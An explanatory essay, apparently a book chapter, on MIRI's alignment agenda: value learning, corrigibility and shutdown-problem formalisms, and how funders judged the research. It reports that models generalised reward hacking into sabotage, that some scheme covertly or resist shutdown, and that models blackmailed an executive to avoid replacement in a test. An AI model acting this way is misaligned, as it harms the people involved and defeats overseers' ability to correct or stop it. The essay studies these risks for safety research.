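A model that judges most plans correctly can still lead a search to a harmful one. Suppose a model judges 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is harmful. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 is excellent and deserves the top score. If a person asks about a single plan, the model will probably be right. But if a system searches a million plans for one with the top score, it will find about 1,000 harmful plans and 100 excellent ones, so a plan picked at random from these will be harmful about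 ten times out of eleven.

Barnett replied that ordinary people can presumably identify what is worth optimising for, and that GPT-4 could do it nearly as well. Soares denied that people can identify this directly, but thought careful people could do so indirectly, by having a system work out what they would conclude after long reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition. If such indirect methods work, he said, specifying values is not especially hard. He attributed 80% or more of the difficulty to getting an AI to aim at any chosen target, even a simple one like diamonds.

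### What each side had written before

The earlier texts give both sides some support. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that making systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" was "not sufficient", and that designers must deliberately build them to pursue those goals. As an analogy, they noted that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this knowledge does not make them object to contraceptives. Soares made the same point in the abstract of his paper on value learning. An earlier essay by Bensinger describes a superintelligence that fully understands human values but still acts on the flawed utility function its programmers gave it.

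These passages show that MIRI distinguished understanding from caring before GPT-4 appeared. Barnett had not denied this, and other passages support his narrower claim. In the agenda's next paragraph, Soares and Fallenstein called writing out an operator's intentions for a computer "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In the paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task".

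Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said two tasks were critical, designing a good process for learning values and connecting the system's search for actions to the result. Barnett's second and third achievements correspond closely to these tasks. According to a page on a MIRI-linked website, as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal way to learn the right function that did not fail immediately.

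MIRI's researchers did treat specifying values as a serious problem separate from motivation, and language models have made it easy to obtain a function that specifies human values at a human level. GPT-4 was strong evidence against their view if they expected the function only to match an ordinary person's judgement, but much weaker evidence if they expected it to withstand a superintelligent search.

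Timing explains part of the confusion. Bensinger said he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language so well before it could match people at science. A later reviewer of Barnett's post described the older view as a trap, in which only a superintelligence could extract human values, but it would kill everyone before it became useful. Language models offer a way out because people can consult them while they are still weak enough to be fairly safe.

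Another commenter thought this changes less than it seems to. A better model of the world makes every concept easier to refer to, including the wrong ones. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, so the important question is whether human values have become simpler relative to the alternatives. For example, "do what people want" and "do what people will approve of" may both have become easy to learn. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the reversed reward is about as simple as the real one.

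A year later, Barnett restated his argument in terms of behaviour. Many people around 2015 had imagined an AI that would follow a flawed instruction to its literal extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant. He returned to the dispute in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), where he and his co-authors complain that their critics have no standard argument that anyone could respond to. But researchers can at least partly test MIRI's claim about motivation by checking whether a model still acts on its values in situations unlike its training.

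### How trained values carry over

Developers commonly teach a language model what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give answers scores that predict people's choices. The second model often uses the tea formula with β fixed at 1, so if people prefer one answer 88% of the time, its score is 2 higher than the other's. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to prefer flattering answers because of a bias, those answers get high scores, just as they would if people valued flattery, and the language model learns to flatter.

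Training can also use written principles. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. On tasks unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that a principle learned in one setting can change behaviour in others. But the trained models also produced more remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

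Human feedback carried over less well in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

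They then trained the model with human feedback on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Using more varied situations in the feedback training helped. So did telling the model during the programming tasks that cheating was acceptable, which reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated. What the model learned about values seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context, which a theory of simple rewards for actions would not predict.

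In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested more directly the difference between knowing what is right and caring about it. They placed models in an invented company where an executive planned to replace them, and where the models could find out about his affair. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had trained partly on written principles, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which shows that a model can judge an action correctly and still take it. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the 96% figure doesn't estimate how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

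In the August 2026 experiments with automated researchers, the improvements carried over to hidden tests, but the best methods made the least progress on sycophancy. Sycophancy is also the fault that models are most likely to learn from human feedback, because the people who give the feedback like to hear that they are right.

These results are evidence against the view that training cannot affect a model's motivation, since both feedback and written principles changed what models did in new situations. They are also evidence against treating a model's good moral judgement as a sign that it will act well. None of them involves a system that searches for plans far beyond human ability, so they provide almost no evidence for or against Soares's claim about powerful optimisation.

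## Keeping a value learner open to correction

A value learner can be wrong about what people want, so its designers need to be able to stop and change it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent that has no reason to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

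Most agents have a reason to resist correction, because they will usually achieve less of their goal once someone switches them off. Soares and colleagues did not want to build an agent that wants to resist being shut down and then block its attempts. They write that if a toaster design burns the bread, nobody should add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

### The shutdown problem

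They studied a small version of the task, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

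1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to apply the shutdown function if someone presses the button and the normal function if nobody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 1 of the 10, the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its best choice depends on how much the shutdown function pays for shutting down:

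| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent pressing | Cause pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets a utility of 0 when the button is pressed, it prevents the press, and if it gets 20, it causes the press. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button itself might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

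Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this danger is not so serious and recommend giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If such an AI escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that such an AI might also do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

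### Utility indifference

A reward of 10 removes the agent's incentives to cause or prevent the button press only while its work is worth 10. If its prospects improve to 50, it again has a reason to prevent the press. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed adjusting the reward so that the two outcomes stay equally valuable to the agent. He described a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it turned against people. An intelligent AI would first try to take control of the explosives, but an AI that didn't care whether they went off would have no reason to.

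Soares and colleagues adapted this to the shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the normal function, $U_S$ the shutdown function and $a$ the agent's first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If someone does, it gets $U_S + f(a)$, where:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The compensation term $f(a)$ pays the agent what it would have expected without the press and takes away what it expects from shutting down.

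For example, suppose the dam program has to write software for a new gate. Software that ignores the shutdown button is quicker to write, so the normal work is worth 10 instead of 9. But if someone presses the button and the gate keeps moving, the shutdown function gives −1,000.

| Gate software | Value without a press | Shutdown value | Compensation | Total with a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
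| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

In each row, the program gets the same total with or without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. But it prefers the software that ignores the button, because the compensation cancels the loss of 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the gain or how large the harm. It therefore fails the condition about successors and helpers, and it also has no reason to keep its own button working.

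The agent may even have a reason to press the button after bad news, as though that could prevent the bad news. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The value without a press is then 10, and the agent gets 10 in compensation on tails. Building the arm raises its expected value from 5 to 10, so it builds the arm.

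Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem, but they saw no easy way to give the agent a reason to preserve its button. They report that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this second problem but makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. In 2010, Armstrong had recommended compensating for an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement, but an agent can influence a programmer's decision to press a button.

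*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for agents. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts. Holtman proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", so the proof doesn't cover worlds with forces strong enough to break the layer.

### The off-switch game

A machine designed to satisfy a person's preferences, but unsure what they are, could have a positive reason to let that person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple assistance game in which the machine can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Both players get the action's value to the person, or 0 if it doesn't happen.

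Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is rational, a machine does at least as well by waiting for that person's approval as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the machine also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The machine may still wait if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

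Now suppose the machine is 98% sure that the action is good.

- Act: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4
- Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time: 0.98 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.76

The machine now acts without asking, because with these payoffs and this error rate it stops deferring once it is more than about 89% sure. It would still defer to a perfect judge, since doing so would be worth 9.8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any beliefs the machine has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

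Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a confident machine is sometimes right not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for instance, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But they warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines overconfidence caused by a programming error. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, but only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the machine's reward function has a wrong sign, which turns the −50 into +54.

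1. A machine with the error thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.
2. In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and the action is really worth −50. This costs 2.5 on average, which is more than the other cases can make up.
3. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine sees no reason to obey it.
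4. If the programmers hard-wire obedience to the command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores the advice. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
5. If the machine can avoid the situation in which the command works, it does so, and the loss returns.

The machine in Carey's example is uncertain about the value of the risky action, but not about whether its reward function has the wrong sign, which is the uncertainty it needs.

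Carey accepts that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems hold if the machine's initial beliefs and reward function contain no errors. In that case, a machine that is 98% sure would be right to act, and people would lose by making it wait. But if a bug had raised its confidence from 60% to 98%, acting would really be worth −2, and the machine would still do the same calculation. Carey's objection is strong because a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed. He would prefer a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, in a machine with some incentive to keep it. He thinks such a machine is feasible within the theory of assistance games but does not construct one.

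### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player private information. In their example, an AI has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

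| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. Always asking is worth 1 on average. The AI does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking (worth 1 on average) and asks only about modern code (worth 2.5). Under the best strategy, then, the AI sometimes acts without giving the user a chance to switch it off, even though she is perfectly rational.

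If the AI could tell the user which kind of code it had, she would run only compatible code, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if it can communicate everything it observes, or if the user already knows it all. Between these extremes, giving the user more information, giving the AI less, or allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less often. The results assume that the players share the same payoffs, interact only once and lose nothing by asking, and that the human is rational. They concern what is best for both players, so they don't show that every AI that avoids shutdown is acting against its user.

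### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

Elliott Thornley's approach changes the agent's preferences between running for a short time and running for a long time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises his 2024 theorem about agents that can press their own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. Under six assumptions, such an agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and will cause shutdown if it expects to do better by stopping.

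The theorem requires complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between two coins in a short run and three in a long run will prefer the long run if a fourth coin is added to it. Thornley wants an agent that prefers more coins to fewer in runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. This agent would still choose between the short and long runs at random, even if the long run had four coins.

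Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to have such preferences. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the round. It plays many rounds that look identical to it. The reward for a coin worth $c$ is:

$$\lambda^{N - n/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $N$ is how often it has chosen that length before, $n$ is the number of earlier rounds, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all four earlier rounds. If it collects everything it can in the next run, it earns $0.9^{2} = 0.81$ for a long run and $0.9^{-2} = 1.23$ for a short one. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best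 policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward does this, and the agents they trained learned to do it. These agents needed only a little more training than ordinary agents to collect coins effectively.

It is harder to show that an advanced agent with these preferences would allow shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, an earlier account of the proposal, Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Dominance, which has the agent compare its options separately for each possible time of shutdown. Suppose that by resisting shutdown the agent would lose one coin whether it then ran for a short or a long time, but would make a long run more likely. Resisting is worse for each length of run, so the agent doesn't resist. This argument covers only resistance that makes the agent lose something, and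 it assumes that training can produce the principle and that the agent will keep it. A commenter on *The shutdown problem* doubted that training could produce it and guessed, without much confidence, that such an absolute constraint would cripple an agent.

### Putting obedience above the task

Another approach is to rank objectives so that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that designers need this kind of ranking together with incomplete preferences and uncertainty about what people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives, in this order:

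1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that remove future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the task score lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough in the simplest case. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14. Waiting already gets the best possible score for the off switch, so acting could add at most 8 for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task. These gains total 13, which is less than the loss of 14, so the agent waits.

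Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, even if the person makes mistakes or lacks information. This avoids Garber and colleagues' result because the agent gets a reward for deferring, whether or not deferring helps the person. An obedient agent can still do harm, and Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit overall assumes the person switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than stopping.

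The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi allows for small errors in the agent's scores and planning, and gives an upper limit on the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or causes irreversible side effects. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now, and $M$ is at least the sum of the first four weights. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and $M$ is more than four times that weight, so the theorem can apply only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. At such values, the limit on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round, which makes it almost useless for long tasks.

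The condition about successors holds by definition, because Nayebi assumes that every new agent inherits the five objectives unchanged. He also proves that if someone has altered an agent, no general method can always determine whether it will ever become incorrigible, though one can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. The five scores also have to be accurate in every situation the agent might meet, which brings back much of the difficulty that Carey described.

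### Shutdown resistance in trained models

Trained models have sometimes acted to preserve their goals or keep running. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on language models that resisted shutdown when a task was incomplete. This partly confirms the agenda's prediction. Soares and colleagues expected corrigibility problems once agents had enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling their shutdown code or manipulating their programmers, and some models have evidently reached that point.

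But Soares and colleagues also argued that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Evidence that some models sometimes resist shutdown supports a much weaker claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. One of its objections is that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random, so a model could have one of the goals to which the result doesn't apply.

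A model that resists shutdown while its task is unfinished may have inferred that it can't finish after shutdown, as the agenda predicted. It may also have learned from training to keep going past anything that interrupts a task, without reasoning about how shutdown would affect its goals. Telling the model that another system will finish the task equally well could help distinguish these explanations. A model whose only goal is the result would then have no reason to resist, while one with a habit of pushing past interruptions might resist anyway.

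## Judging whether the programme was worth pursuing

Donors had to decide whether to pay for MIRI's research long before anyone could test it on an advanced AI system. In 2012, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, people kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whether to support it. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, advised against it. He thought the institute's arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

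### Tools and agents

Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute built a superintelligent agent with a goal it believed to be safe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of security. Even with the right goal, the agent's model of the world could be wrong. Karnofsky expected complicated plans to fail when people could not test and adjust them along the way.

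Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, but a tool shows the user the action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so he expected that a very intelligent AI could too. It could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

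Karnofsky's third objection was that the theory would probably be irrelevant by the time anyone needed it. Specialised programs might change the world so much that early work on general AI would look like an attempt to design Facebook before the Internet existed. Programmers also tend to judge a program's intelligence by how helpful its answers are, so good behaviour might develop along with intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

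Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. It had published little and had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

Yudkowsky replied that building a tool would require most of the same research. The tool would have to predict the world, identify its user within its model of the world, and search through far more plans than it could check one by one. Its plans would also be hard to explain. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, nobody could confirm this by reading the sequence. Designers could make the tool prefer plans that people understand, but it would then choose explanations for their effect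 on people, and a misleading explanation might score best.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could review them. A system administrator in the discussion described writing programs that at first only answer a question, then letting them act unsupervised once they prove reliable. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

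Developers have since done what the administrator described, for example with the agents in the August 2026 experiments on automated alignment research. Karnofsky's point about feedback has held up better, because those agents made progress by trying methods and measuring the results.

Karnofsky himself gave up much of the argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the risk. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no academic discipline had the relevant expertise. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had seen no AI researcher use his tool argument against *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risk. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which might make an effective agent easier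 to build than an effective tool. By then he took the risk seriously, but he still had to judge whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce it.

### The review of 2016

In 2016, Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. It was considering a large grant to MIRI and found the research unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised a review:

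1. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about themselves.
2. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up.
3. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers.
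4. The fifth result was an early version of logical induction. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and both wrote reviews.
5. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff.
6. The advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The advisers were well qualified but not neutral about research priorities, since all four had just helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which offered a rival list of problems.

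Most reviewers found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for the HOL4 proof assistant, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes that review and two internal reviews of the same paper.

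Open Philanthropy likened the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. This was a harsh verdict, given that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. But the five results were only part of MIRI's output and were not representative of its best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff to find out what further hiring might achieve, and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

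A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 instead, with a strong chance of renewal the next year. It acknowledged that it could have made a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers:

- MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right goals in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else was discussing it.
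- Its research might attract more technical people to the field and bring in different approaches.
- Few people were qualified to assess the work. Christiano had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about it.
- MIRI's senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risk, and that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience with machine learning.

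### Whether reviewers could see the value

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. Soares (2016) published these predictions with his comments on the reviews, and considered the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. He had given one paper an 8% chance of outside reviewers thinking it was good, and another a 20% chance.

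Soares agreed that these two papers were technically easy. MIRI had finished the main proof of one in less than a week. He thought they were valuable because they showed that two desirable abilities are hard to combine: respecting the logical relationships between claims, and learning from patterns in which claims turn out to be true. The obvious method for either ruled out the other. Seeing this conflict helped Garrabrant find logical induction, which combines both.

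If Soares's predictions were right, bad reviews are only weak evidence that the research is unimportant. Suppose reviewers would dismiss an important result 92% of the time and an unimportant one 98% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a result is important should be about 48% sure after a bad review. But the same reasoning makes it very hard for outsiders to find out that MIRI is wrong, and a group that expects experts to miss its achievements needs some other way to demonstrate them.

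A critic on an online forum thought weak research was a better explanation than misunderstanding. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, so MIRI could hardly have expected more sympathetic readers. If 100 hours of study had not convinced Dewey, the critic saw little chance of MIRI persuading the wider field.

Soares blamed his own explanations for part of this. Dewey had asked which failures would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to name some. He later thought he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose most of its problems by matching them to particular failures. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found many misunderstandings.

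There was also confusion about which papers to review. Soares had selected papers for their role in MIRI's thinking. If he had wanted to impress people with individual results, he might have chosen Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem and the paper on the grain of truth problem. MIRI did submit the grain of truth paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

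### A larger grant a year later

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for giving MIRI a large grant was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants to other AI safety projects by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

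The renewal supports Soares's complaint that the 2016 papers were a poor way to judge the research, since they were steps towards the result that impressed this reviewer. The renewal is weaker evidence that the research would make AI safer. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

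### Dewey's estimate

The 2016 announcement had given only the review's conclusions. In 2017, Dewey published his own reasoning about highly reliable agent design, the part of the agenda to which all five reviewed results belonged. He found it hard to get a clear argument for the work from his conversations with MIRI, and settled on this one:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough.
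2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. Designers therefore need such an account before they build the system.

Soares thought this was a decent summary but changed the third step. He said that some mistakes look small early in the design but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision has caused security flaws for decades.

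Soares did not expect every bug to be a disaster. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because its AI did not work, or because the team could see that the AI was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

Dewey accepted that theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose reasoning they could not describe well enough to trust. He doubted that MIRI's research would provide the description. His rough estimates were:

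- There was about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI systems.
- If the theory matured and people did little other alignment research, there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help them build aligned systems.
- There was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising.
- Taking that other research into account, there was about a 10% chance that a mature theory would significantly help.

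The first estimate was low partly because Dewey knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or prevent a problem in a real one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought MIRI needed the theory to do more than inspire. A practical system could only approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

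Soares answered that basic theory is useful in a less direct way. Engineers rely on ideas from Bayes, Shannon and Turing to choose their methods and tell whether they are making progress. In his view, AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and he expected a good theory of it to help people understand many kinds of system. His examples show how valuable a successful theory can be, but they are weaker evidence of how often attempts to find one succeed, because people forget the theories that led nowhere.

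Dewey also saw the work's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He admitted that a lack of support can be misleading. For example, few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a very significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed poor communication and social barriers. But researchers at Berkeley had adopted MIRI's questions about value learning and corrigibility, so MIRI's unusual style could not fully explain their lack of interest in the rest of its work.

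Dewey preferred an alternative, "learning to reason from humans", which he based largely on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would also learn to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or when it was unsure they would approve. Dewey thought this approach suited the machine learning of the time. He also thought that if MIRI's theory turned out to be necessary, failures in earlier systems would probably show this. A commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had tried to find its faults.

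Later experiments give Dewey's alternative some support, since training models to reason about written rules made covert actions rarer. But some models have used blackmail after reasoning that it was unethical, so developers also have to make sure that a model acts on the reasoning that people approve of.

Dewey was still open to some funding despite his 10% estimate, because other AI researchers and funders would probably neglect this work, and a grant could make a real difference if it proved valuable. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to continue the work and find out whether he had underestimated it.

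### Whether there is a theory to find

People who disagree with Dewey's first estimate often disagree about what kind of concept rationality is. In "Realism about rationality", a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared rationality with momentum and biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a physicist can use this definition to make exact predictions about a collision. Fitness is also a useful concept, but no short formula gives the fitness of a particular tiger in a particular forest. Ngo expected rationality to be more like fitness, but he thought that many people who shared MIRI's outlook expected it to be like momentum, with one ideal decision theory and a simple account of intelligence in general.

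Demski replied that he did not believe in one true theory of rationality either. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people describe with words such as "agency" and "intelligence", and he saw little hope for AI safety while that confusion lasted. On this view, the research can be worthwhile even if it never produces an equation like the one for momentum.

Rohin Shah thought it mattered whether a theory was precise enough for people to build further theories and systems on it. A rule about rational agents that is right 95% of the time would be a good guide to a single decision. But if a safety argument applies the rule 20 times and the errors are independent, the whole argument is right only about 36% of the time. Physicists and engineers can stack many layers of reasoning because the errors in each layer are tiny. An argument about a long series of successor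 systems would need similar precision.

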